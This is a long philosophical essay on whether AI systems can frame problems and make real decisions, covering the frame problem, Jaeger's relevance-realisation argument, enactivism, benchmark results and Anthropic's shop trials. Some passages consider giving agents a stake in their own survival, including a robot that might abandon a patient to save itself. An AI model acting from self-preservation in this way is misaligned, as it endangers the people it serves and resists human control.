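In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) complains that philosophers now use the name for objections to computational models of the mind that are "merely superficially related" to the original problem. His complaint is fair, since the logicians' success with the original problem stands even though it does not settle the wider one. Dennett thought the wider problem faced anyone who wanted to explain thinking, and he credited AI with discovering it. Someone who makes a midnight snack relies on knowing that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. Psychologists have to explain how she uses such facts without ever running through them.

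### Dreyfus and the regress of frames

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, turned the problem into an argument against the whole approach. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed giving programs "frames", which are descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program must recognise a birthday party before it can use the birthday-party frame. If it uses another frame to do this, it needs yet another to select that one, and so on.

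For example, a program might have a frame for hand surgery that lists success rates, recovery times and costs. For the violinist, the program would have to switch to a frame for the possible end of a career. A programmer could add a rule to check the patient's occupation. But that rule would fail for a retired violinist who still plays every evening, and an exception for her would need its own exceptions.

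Dreyfus says AI researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the difficulty by building "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they fixed the few relevant features beforehand. Rodney Brooks later built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an inner model of the world. Dreyfus welcomed this as an important advance. But the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and could not cope with changes in what was relevant, so in his view they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

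His own account of human skill comes from Merleau-Ponty. Experience changes how things look to a skilled person, as a city looks different to someone who has learned their way around it. The skilled person does not collect neutral facts and then decide which ones matter. When a response turns out badly, she learns to tell apart situations that used to seem the same, and these then call for more refined responses.

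This account counts strongly against Minsky's frames but much less clearly against today's AI. Training a neural network also uses errors to adjust its responses until it treats similar-looking cases differently, and engineers don't write a list of relevant facts. Some philosophers argue that the frame problem still arises for neural networks, but they need a different argument from the one about frames for birthday parties.

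### From rules to all algorithms

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made such an argument about algorithms in general. One of their examples is an engine block. People can use it as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners, but they could not have deduced the second use from the first. People find new uses for an object when they encounter it with a particular need, so nobody can list them all in advance.

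Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, developed this into an argument about the nature of thought. By relevance realisation they mean picking out what matters in a situation from an indefinite number of features. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a large world, nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter.
2. An algorithm always works within a formal frame that somebody has fixed beforehand.
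3. To choose the frame by optimisation, an algorithm would need a further frame in which to search for the best one, and so on without end.
4. Organisms do pick out what matters.
5. Therefore, relevance realisation is not an algorithm.

The first step rests on the claim that relevant features have nothing in common except that they are relevant. No property makes a thing matter in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. So no general definition could generate the list of relevant features.

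Jaeger and colleagues also explain why rules of thumb such as Simon's satisficing do not solve the problem. A house seller who takes the first good offer already has a goal, a set of possible actions and a sense that this sale is like others. To have any of these, she must already have worked out what is relevant, which is the ability the rule was supposed to explain.

Jaeger and colleagues propose that an organism keeps adjusting the balance between competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting what it has found, as things go well or badly. They call this opponent processing. A bacterium that meets sugar and a toxin in the same place has to trade off feeding against avoiding harm. Whatever it does changes its surroundings, which changes what it can do next and which goals it can pursue. They argue that goals, actions and affordances shape one another so thoroughly that nobody can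 state the space of possibilities beforehand.

They allow that a program can "superficially mimic or emulate" the process. They deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it.

If the argument succeeds, it establishes the human-process claim. It would also strongly support the machine-limit claim, at least for decisions that require framing.

### What a trained network has fixed in advance

A language model's designers choose its architecture, the form of its input and its training objective in advance. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that these, together with the training data and the code, make up the model's entire world, which it can never leave. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly describes a "prediction frame problem", in which a model remains limited to the data and the kinds of symbol it started with.

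But "frame" here can mean either the format in which information arrives or a view of what the problem is. A language model takes in strings of symbols from a fixed set, but this does not determine which features of a situation it can take into account. The violinist can tell it about features that nobody had to list beforehand, such as that her hand hurts less in warm rooms, that her quartet is about to break up, or that her sister regretted a similar operation.

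People have fixed formats too. Everything a person sees has to pass through the light-sensitive cells in their eyes, more than 100 million in each, yet nobody concludes from this that people live in a small world. So an algorithm's fixed frame is a format, while the frames in the regress are views about what matters. The argument works only if "frame" has the same meaning throughout.

Jaeger replies that a living being makes its own senses, whereas an engineer has to provide a robot's camera and the rules for encoding what it records. This is a real difference, but it concerns where the format came from. The violinist's body built her eyes, but she had no say in how they work, and she can no more add a new sense than a robot can. If the format's origin matters, it must be for some further reason, such as a connection with having goals of one's own.

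Most language models have a more practical limitation, which is that they do not keep learning after training. They can use new information while it remains in the conversation, but their parameters stay the same. This might well make a model a poor adviser over several years. But a program can change its own parameters as it runs, so the limitation does not apply to all algorithms.

### Whether training can stop the regress

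The regress starts only if a system has to choose its frame by searching a defined set of frames, which organisms don't do. The bacterium compares sugar levels because natural selection left it with a mechanism that responds to sugar, not because it considered the alternatives. The explanation of what matters to it ends there, or at least shifts to its ancestors.

Training can end the regress for a machine in the same way. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which the network gives each earlier word in a text a score s for its bearing on the word it is processing. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

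weight of word i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Suppose a patient's message mentions "violin", "finger" and "Tuesday", and at one step their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "violin" has the most influence on what comes next. If the text turns to booking an appointment, the scores change and "Tuesday" may come first. The numbers that produce the scores were adjusted in training. No programmer wrote a rule for this case, and the network applies no further rule to choose between rules. A real model repeats this step many times, and the weights are at best a rough guide to what affected its answer, but the example shows how a computation can give more weight to some features than others without starting a regress.

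Jaeger and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that programs can learn from the results of their actions, but say this happens only in a small world, because somebody outside the system supplies the target. They also say that an algorithm with several frames and rules for switching between them merely has one larger frame.

The point about a larger frame also applies to people. Someone could describe a newborn's nervous system, together with the ways experience can change it, as one very large frame. Jaeger and colleagues would say that no such description could be complete, because the possibilities open to living things keep changing as they evolve. That may be true of life over millions of years, but it does not follow that a violinist does something no algorithm could do when she thinks, one afternoon, of asking about a splint.

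The point about targets is stronger, since engineers choose what to train a model for, and nobody chose the bacterium's goal of staying alive. But it does not show that relevance leads to a regress, because a target supplied from outside can stop a regress as effectively as one from within.

### Fallible organisms and complete theories

The premise that organisms pick out what matters is true only if it allows for mistakes. The fire commander, for example, did not think of tying a rope to the woman's wrists until after she had fallen. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued in 1987 that the frame problem loses much of its force because people also fail to foresee consequences they had all the information to work out, and a robot should not have to meet a higher standard.

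The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this does not explain how people decide what to consider and what to ignore. He compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. His reply is a good one to anyone who claims to have explained human thought, but it does not show that an algorithm couldn't make these decisions about as well as people do.

Jaeger and colleagues hold algorithms to a stricter standard than organisms. They argue that no limited being could construct a universal formal theory of relevance. But organisms have no universal method either, only abilities that work well enough in the situations they tend to meet. To conclude that these abilities are not algorithmic, one would have to show that no algorithm could work well enough in those situations. The impossibility of a universal theory does not show this. Chess programs, for example, can beat any human player without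 a complete theory of chess.

### The comparison with Gödel's theorem

Jaeger and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing it with a result in mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a complete and consistent formal basis. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that this was impossible. He showed that if a formal system is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program could list, then some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that if even mathematics cannot be completely formalised, it is hardly surprising that the large world cannot be either.

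The analogy with Gödel makes their conclusion easier to believe but does not prove it. Gödel had a precise definition of a formal system and constructed a statement that could be neither proved nor disproved within it. Nobody has done anything similar for relevance. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) make a related point about physics. Physicists have proved that some questions about mathematical models are undecidable, but every such proof depends on some form of infinity, and nobody has shown that nature itself contains undecidable processes.

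Gödel's theorem also gives people no obvious advantage over machines. A mathematician can see that the undecidable statement is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and for a complicated enough system she may have no way to tell. A pocket calculator can still do arithmetic even though no formal system proves every truth about numbers. Similarly, a program might still find the splint even if relevance can't be completely formalised.

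The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen claimed that living systems are not computable. Matteo Mossio and colleagues (2009) responded by expressing his model of an organism in a standard programming formalism. Jaeger and colleagues concede the point in a footnote, writing that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". In their view, the program reproduces the model's circular structure, but an organism also builds the material parts that carry the structure out. That seems right, but it makes their title's claim that thought is "fundamentally not computational" harder to interpret, because a process may involve more than computation and still have results that a computer can reproduce.

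### Imitation and good decisions

Whether imitation is enough depends on its purpose. Someone who imitates a chess master's moves well enough will win the game, whereas an imitation meal feeds nobody. The violinist wants the AI adviser to mention the splint and to ask what she would do if she could no longer play. If it does so reliably, for her and for patients in unusual circumstances, it makes no difference to her hand whether the adviser has realised what is relevant or only mimicked doing so.

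Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the imitation will eventually fail, because some part of the world always escapes the formalism. This would be a serious warning if they could say where to expect the failures. But any failure fits their view, and so does any success, which they can class as mimicry. This makes the argument hard to use for deciding which tasks to give to a machine. People making that decision will learn more from how often a system misses something important and how bad the results are.

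### Enactivists who accept computation

Some enactivists think their view doesn't require them to reject computation. In *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, Gonçalves (2025) defends the enactive account of sense-making and argues that it is compatible with computation properly understood. He uses the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account, on which a physical mechanism computes because of how it transforms its states, even if those states have no meaning. Gonçalves adds that theorists have some freedom in describing a system as computing, but that the system's causal structure limits which descriptions are correct.

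This weakens the contrast between organisms that find things meaningful and algorithms that only manipulate symbols. If computation does not require symbols that already have meaning, it might be part of how an organism comes to find things meaningful. But Gonçalves argues only that enactivism is compatible with computation, which does not show that people decide by computing.

A researcher's blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* goes further and recommends Tomasz Korbak's "computational enactivism", which combines Rosen's models of organisms with active inference, the theory behind Priorelli and colleagues' simulated arm. The review also objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only conventional computers. It suggests that machines whose rules can change, or many communicating machines, could avoid the regress.

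The first half of this objection is sound, but an ordinary computer can already run programs that rewrite their own rules and can simulate many machines working in parallel. The review then concludes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. This would grant most of what Jaeger and colleagues argue, since a Turing machine can do whatever today's computers can. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands point out that every general model of computation so far has turned out to have the same power as a Turing machine.

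They draw a more useful distinction of their own, between the claim that a computer can model a system and the claim that the system itself computes. A Watt governor, for example, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and close a valve. Most people would say that the governor does not compute anything, although an engineer can describe its motion with equations.

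The governor example supports Jaeger and colleagues' warning that a successful computer model of a mind does not show that the mind is a computer. But an engineer can replace the governor with a digital controller that calculates how far to close the valve. In the same way, a computer might pick out what matters even if people do so without computing.

### Tests in unfamiliar settings

If algorithms cannot frame problems, AI systems should do badly when nobody tells them what the problem is. This is difficult to test with a written prompt, because whoever writes the prompt has already chosen which features of the situation to mention, and so has done much of the framing. Dennett's first robot, for example, would have had an easier task if someone had given it a description that mentioned the wagon, the battery and the bomb. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding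 Problems (2025)* has this limitation, since it presents the frame problem to language models as a written prompt.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI systems, released a better test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the best score by a leading AI model at release was 0.50%, according to the Foundation's April rescoring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

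In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The 99.9% comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can draw on at any one time. The 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models from different companies, so only that score belongs in the comparison with Claude Opus 5.

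The gap between the two scores matters for framing because managing the context partly means deciding which earlier observations to keep available. The model did far better with software designed to help with that task. A proponent of the embedded account would expect this, since people also do better with good notes. The 99.9% is therefore a score for the model and its software together.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence against the idea that an algorithm can only solve problems that somebody has stated for it. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms cannot deal with ill-defined problems and that he saw no realistic prospect of this changing soon. But the games are still micro-worlds in Dreyfus's sense, because each has fixed controls and a winning condition that a designer chose, even though the player does not know them. A model that discovers the goal of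 a game has found a frame that was already there, whereas the violinist has no hidden goal to discover.

Anthropic's trials of a model as a shopkeeper are closer to a large world, although their results are harder to measure. *Project Vend* (2025), by Anthropic and Andon Labs, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It was supposed to make a profit, but it lost money.

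Some of its mistakes look like failures to notice what mattered. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept selling them after a customer pointed this out. It offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It also did some things well, such as starting an advance-order service when an employee suggested one.

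Anthropic reported in December 2025 on a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which the shop mostly avoided losing money. One of the most effective changes was making the model follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Even so, the AI agents running the business were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until someone told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures in the United States.

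The onion contract is weak evidence of the frame problem. Anything might be relevant to a sale, including a law from 1958, but many human shopkeepers would not have known about that law either, and Anthropic did not run a comparison in which a person managed the same shop. The $100 offer is a clearer failure, because almost any shopkeeper would have seen the opportunity. The improvement in the second phase suggests that such failures depend on the model and its tools rather than on a limit that applies to every algorithm. However, part of that improvement came from people who noticed what the model kept missing and wrote it into a checklist, so they did some of the work of judging what was relevant.

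Anthropic also chose the aim in both trials of the shop. The model could work out that a new product might help it make a profit, but it had not decided that the shop should make a profit. This matters a great deal to Jaeger and colleagues, who write that if nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to it, however well it performs. This claim does not depend on the regress, and a higher test score would not refute it.

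## The argument that a decider must have something at stake

A chess program picks moves that help it win, but a defeat costs it nothing. Jaeger and colleagues think the same is true of everything that today's AI systems do, because nothing can go well or badly for them. Applied to decisions, this view leads to the following argument:

1. To decide is to prefer one outcome to another for oneself.
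2. Preferring an outcome for oneself requires goals of one's own.
3. Such goals arise only in a system that must keep acting in order to go on existing.
4. Present AI systems are not like that.
5. Therefore, present AI systems select outputs but do not decide.

Jaeger defends the third and fourth premises. He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside it, so a self-driving car or a language model acts on somebody's behalf or does not act at all. In his words, an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". But his argument is about agency, so a conclusion about decisions also depends on the first premise, which is the easiest to attack.

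If the argument succeeds, it supports the machine-limit claim, but only for systems like today's. Extending it to every computing system would require showing that no computer could ever have to keep itself going. The argument would also support the human-process claim. If a person decides only because she has something to lose, then computation alone is not deciding, though every step by which she reaches her choice might still be computation. The missing-inputs claim does not depend on whether a decider must be alive.

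### How staying alive could give rise to goals

The third premise owes most to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who started from metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, but an animal must keep replacing its matter or die. It therefore has to achieve its own existence, and it can fail. Jonas called mortality "the narrow door" through which value entered an otherwise indifferent universe.

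Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, connect this idea with biology. Immanuel Kant contrasted artefacts, which serve a purpose outside themselves, with organisms, whose parts exist because of and for one another. A tree grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant thought people cannot help seeing organisms as purposeful, but he did not conclude that they really are. Jonas did, on the grounds that a living person knows from her own case what it is to want to go on living, and can recognise the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical.

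This appeal to one's own case is a weak step. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or fighting one another. We might be projecting in the same way when we see a bacterium as striving. *Living systems* asks whether living things differ enough from the rest of nature to justify talk of purpose and valuation. Varela and Humberto Maturana themselves described living systems as purposeless when they introduced their theory in the 1970s.

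The central concept of that theory is autopoiesis, or self-production. Weber and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components which

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain in which they exist.

A precarious system stops existing unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A wine glass is fragile but not precarious, because it can last for centuries in a cupboard without doing anything.

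By definition, an autopoietic cell either produces itself or does not, so autopoiesis alone cannot make one living state better than another. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity as a condition. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival, and can act to turn back before it reaches them.

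Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units, and the store is at 40 and falling by 5 a minute. If the cell were autopoietic (self-producing) but not adaptive, it would carry on unchanged and die after six minutes. An adaptive cell would respond to the fall while it still had the energy, perhaps by swimming elsewhere. Evan Thompson included adaptivity in his account of life in *Mind in Life* (2007), and Thompson (2011) holds that self-production alone is not enough for purposes and norms. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the basic metabolism.

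### From a bacterium to a company

| | Autopoietic | Precarious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No, it regulates the room |
| Robot that recharges itself | No | No, a flat battery only stops it | Only in a limited way, for its battery |
| Language-model agent with memory and tools | No | Not usually, because people can store and restart it | Only if it monitors threats to its own operation |
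| Company | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if its managers respond to trouble in time |

*E. coli* sometimes swims towards chemicals it cannot use, but one of its receptors responds to changes in the cell's energy supply, which is the kind of monitoring that adaptivity requires. A thermostat monitors only the room's temperature, and if the heating fails, the pipes may freeze and burst but the thermostat is unharmed.

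In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that returned to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low, and many robot vacuum cleaners now do much the same. Such a robot tracks something it needs and acts before the supply runs out. But if it gets stuck under a sofa and its battery runs down, its owner can charge it a month later and it will work as before.

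A language-model agent can keep notes, send emails and run programs, and its owner can suspend it and restart it from the same point. Jaeger treats this as a basic difference from living things, since people can store, erase and reload an algorithm indefinitely. But human embryos can also survive being frozen for years, so surviving a pause cannot be the whole difference. Copying matters more, because an engineer can restore a deleted agent from a backup, but nobody can restore a dead bacterium that way.

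But whether an agent has a backup depends on how people run it. Suppose an agent had to earn the money for its server, and its owner would destroy the only copy of the agent if the money ran out. It would then have to keep acting to go on existing, and it might cut its spending when its balance fell. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the owner has imposed this motivation from outside, whereas a cell falls apart without anyone threatening it. That is true, but the third premise as stated requires only that the system must keep acting to go on existing.

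A company is a harder case for the argument. Di Paolo and colleagues say that systems can generate and sustain their own identities at many levels, and they include institutions in a list of levels of organisation. A company has to keep selling things to pay the people who make and sell them. It replaces staff who leave, and its managers can cut costs before the cash runs out. If this gives a company goals of its own, a decider need not have a living body, and a company run entirely by software might also be a decider. If only the people in the company have anything at stake, having to keep itself going is not enough to give a system goals of its own, and the argument would need a further condition, perhaps the capacity to feel.

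Autopoiesis itself seems too strict a test. Weber and Varela say that a multicellular organism is not itself an autopoietic unit, although it inherits the autonomy of living things through its nervous system, so their exact definition covers the violinist's cells but not the violinist. *Enactive approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes later enactive ideas as extending the original theory of autopoiesis, or perhaps departing from it. The argument is therefore more plausible if it relies on precariousness and adaptivity instead.

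### Machines with needs

If AI systems lack precariousness, engineers might try to build it into them. Man and Damasio, the neurologist behind the somatic marker hypothesis, proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They object that definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leave open "whose goals?" They propose a machine that regulates its own internal states, much as an organism keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a range compatible with life, a process called homeostasis. They expect soft materials to help, and they suggest that such a machine might develop an equivalent of feelings to guide its behaviour. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the idea as building a robot that can sense threats to its own existence.

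Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) later built something much simpler. In *Need is All You Need*, they trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. The rate started at 0.005. After every hundred images, the network could raise it by 0.0005 if it had labelled the current image as a digit from 5 to 9, or lower it by the same amount if it had labelled the image as a digit from 0 to 4. The network tested a simulated copy of itself on recent images, with and without the change, and accepted the change if the copy did better with it.

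The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two digits at random, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9. With a swap every hundred images, the accuracy of a network with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance, while the network with "needs" continued to improve. When the labels stayed the same, the network with the fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate.

This experiment shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its own learning, but it does not show that vulnerability was what helped. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose learning rate stayed fixed and one whose rate changed at random, but not with an ordinary program that tries both a higher and a lower rate every hundred images and keeps the better one. The network was also not precarious, since a bad choice could make it worse at recognising digits but would not stop the program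 from running. Man and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for labelling arbitrary values "homeostatic". The value in their own network does affect how it works, but they still decided that a 7 should speed up learning and a 2 should slow it down.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) goes further and recommends agents that can die. It argues that robots for eldercare, disaster response and space missions will cope better with the unexpected, and have a basis for caring about others, if they must maintain themselves and may fail. The claim about coping is a reasonable engineering hypothesis, but the claim about care is doubtful, since a robot that feared for its existence might leave a patient in a burning building. Man and colleagues see the danger, asking of robots built for self-preservation "what could possibly go wrong?", and they refer to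 the 2019 proposal to also give such machines empathy. But a person can understand what someone else feels without being kind, as a skilled torturer does.

Jaeger doubts that any simulation could do everything an organism can, and expects that a real artificial agent, if anyone ever makes one, will come out of a biological laboratory.

### Goals from training and goals beyond survival

An AI system's goals come from its training, which Jaeger takes as evidence that they are not its own. But a violinist also gets many of her goals from other people, such as the parents who took her to concerts and the teacher who made her practise. A designed system can also have something at stake. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic bacterial genome into a cell, which then grew and divided. The researchers had chosen the genome, but the cell could starve like any other bacterium.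 A defender of the argument should therefore care less about where a system's goal came from than about whether the system can be worse off if it fails to achieve that goal.

A trained agent may well have preferences in the sense many economists use, since it can rank outcomes and reliably choose accordingly. It may also change its plan when something gets in its way. But it seems to have no way to be worse off. To conclude from this that it cannot decide, we have to assume, as the first premise does, that deciding requires an outcome to be good or bad for the decider.

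The link between goals and survival also looks weak in the human case. The violinist will live whether or not she has the operation. Barrett argues that Weber and Varela leave it unclear what kind of value an organism has, and whether that value still fits an earlier, "purely proscriptive" framework. If value only ruled out what would destroy an organism, it could not rank two options that the organism would survive. Adaptivity helps by making some living states better than others, but Barrett thinks the ambiguity remains. The violinist's distance from death does not explain why she prefers music to comfort.

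People also choose to die. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice among organisms benefits their offspring, relatives or other members of their species, and that people must make a considerable effort to overcome the survival instinct to commit suicide. That may be so, but a hunger striker who overcomes the instinct has still made a decision guided by a goal other than staying alive.

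The best reply is that concern begins with survival, and that people later come to care about other things. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes the capacity to "give a damn" as what motivates people to engage with the world. This includes wanting to be a certain kind of person, and people can care about good or bad things. Caring in this sense describes the violinist much better than self-maintenance does. But the reply explains how people came to care, which does not show that caring could arise in no other way. Suppose doctors could restore the violinist from a perfect copy whenever she died. She would have much less to fear from death, but she would still mind losing the use of her fingers and have to decide about the operation.

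### Judges and examiners

Courts and schools often look for deciders who have nothing at stake. A judge steps aside if she owns shares in a company that is suing in her court, and an examiner does not mark his own daughter's paper. Both still make decisions in other cases, so deciding cannot require preferring an outcome *for oneself*, and the first premise is false as it stands. Giving an artificial judge something to lose would also give litigants a way to threaten or bribe it.

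A defender of the argument can weaken the premise to say that a decider must be able to have stakes, even if it has none in the case at hand. An impartial judge still understands loss. When she sends someone to prison for ten years, she knows what that means partly because her own years are limited.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita discusses a proposal that would do without this kind of understanding. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg suggest asking people which features should matter when doctors choose who receives a donated kidney. Age, health and time on the waiting list might count, while race and religion would not. Researchers would correct the answers for bias and use them, along with ethical rules, to train an AI system. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope the system would judge as an ideal observer would, without the usual human errors.

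DeVita replies that moral knowledge comes from living among other people, and that a system would lack it even if it reliably predicted their judgements. He imagines a hospital overwhelmed after a pile-up and argues that the mixture of medical facts and moral considerations is too complex to compute. This claim seems too sweeping. Rescuers at such accidents often use a procedure called START, which sorts casualties by their breathing, their circulation, and whether they can walk and follow simple instructions. A computer could apply those rules, though they do not settle every hard choice that follows. DeVita also cites lawsuits that blame a chatbot for its part in a suicide and a killing. Such cases are evidence that an AI system can respond terribly when a life is at stake, but they do not show that it failed because it lacked a living body.

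A judge has to know how bad a loss would be for the person who suffers it, but she need not have suffered it herself. If she has no children, she can learn from parents what losing custody is like, and a violinist can explain what it would mean to stop playing. Language models learn from a vast number of such accounts, and researchers can test how well a model predicts which losses people will mind most. A defender of the argument can say that the judge builds on losses of her own, while the model has none. The two do learn differently, but it does not follow that the model's verdicts would be worse.

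She also has to take the loss seriously. A living body does not guarantee this, since some people can describe another person's suffering accurately and remain indifferent to it, although they are as mortal as anyone else. A living body might still be necessary, because every being we know to care about anything is alive. But that is weak evidence about what machines could do, since every chess player was also alive until computers began to play.

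## Decisions for which the data do not yet exist

Chess programs can learn from millions of finished games, but some decisions have no such record. A person may have to act before anyone can have evidence that her plan will work. Or her choice may change what she cares about, making her present values a poor guide to how she will judge the result. Several writers argue that past data cannot settle either kind of decision.

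### The Wright brothers and the evidence against flight

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory of what might be possible and then act to produce the evidence for it. They argue that new knowledge depends on mismatches between belief and evidence, which they call data-belief asymmetries. Psychologists usually treat these mismatches as errors, such as wishful thinking, and a common view of rational belief is that a person should believe something only as strongly as the evidence supports it.

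The main example is powered flight, which many scientists thought impossible around 1900. The geologist Joseph LeConte compared birds, found none over 50 pounds that could fly, and concluded that people never would. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, died in 1896 while trying to fly. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, the scientist Samuel Langley's attempt failed in front of a large audience, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

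Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother Orville studied why earlier machines had failed and divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds position their wings in a turn and built a wind tunnel to compare wing shapes cheaply and safely. For full-sized trials, they asked the US Weather Bureau where they could find steady wind, open space and soft sand, and chose Kitty Hawk in North Carolina.

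Their work on lift shows why they needed new data. They calculated it as

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. Engineers had long taken k to be about 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. For a wing of 300 square feet with a C of 0.5 in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, that predicts 300 pounds of lift. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they worked out that k was nearer 0.0033, which gives 198 pounds. They then measured C for many shapes in the tunnel. Nobody could have got either number from the weights of birds. The formula also exposes the gap in LeConte's argument, because lift grows with the square of speed, and an engine can supply more power than a bird's muscles.

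*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, offers a way to describe the difference by extending the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" to four levels of reasoning. The levels are predicting what will happen if things go on as they are, estimating the effect of a familiar action, working out what an untried action would do, and building a new model that makes a desired result possible. LeConte's comparison of birds belongs to the first level, the wind-tunnel tests belong to the second, and dividing flight into three solvable problems comes close to the fourth.

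### Whether the brothers had to defy the evidence

Felin and Holweg admit that they "opportunistically selected" a belief that turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which unlikely beliefs are delusions. Suppose a thousand people each ignore the evidence and pursue an idea that has a 1% chance of working. About ten will succeed, and historians will write about those ten. Their success does not show that ignoring the evidence is a good policy, because the other 990 ignored it too. Lilienthal and Langley also believed that people could fly, but they failed, so the Wrights' method explains their success better than that belief does.

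The evidence was also less one-sided than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before he died, and in 1896 one of Langley's unpiloted steam-powered machines flew more than half a mile.

Even someone who accepted the pessimistic evidence could have had good reason to experiment. Suppose she gives powered flight a 5% chance. A full-sized machine would cost her 20 and be worth 200 if it flew, so building it without testing has an expected value of 0.05 × 200 − 20 = −10. If tests costing 1 would reliably show whether the machine could work, she would build it only after a good result, and testing first would have an expected value of 0.05 × (200 − 20) − 1 = 8. She should run the tests, although she thinks the machine probably won't fly.

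The record of failed flights supplies at most the 5% probability of success. The 200 depends on how much she values flying, and the idea of testing wings in a tunnel isn't in the record either. The flight case supports the missing-inputs claim, that data alone do not determine a decision, but it doesn't show that people must believe more strongly than the evidence warrants. Felin and Holweg can reply that people with a 5% belief rarely persist through years of failure, and that Lord Kelvin, who had no faith in flight, declined to join the Aeronautical Society. That may be true of people, but it concerns their motivation, and a machine might not need such a belief to persist.

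*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, published in Communications of the ACM, restates the argument as a defence of "counter-to-data" reasoning. One of its examples is Airbnb, whose founders believed that strangers would stay in each other's homes if a website could make them trust one another. Hotel and investment experts dismissed the idea. Airbnb is another success story, but the article also cites studies of start-ups in general. In one, disagreement among expert judges was the best predictor of a start-up's later success. In another, investors who relied on data analysis favoured companies that resembled earlier ones and were less likely to back a major success.

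These findings are a good reason not to choose start-ups by their resemblance to past winners. They are a weaker reason to keep algorithms out of the choice, because if disagreement among judges predicts success, a program can measure that disagreement and use it.

### AI systems that propose and test theories

Felin and Holweg think a language model can't go beyond what people have already written. They imagine one trained on every scientific text up to 1633, when Galileo was defending his view that the Earth goes round the Sun, and expect it would have called his view delusional. Felin repeats the example in a debate that Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) published as *Can AI Do Strategy?* He adds that researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models on texts written before fixed dates, such as 1913, so that people can test the idea.

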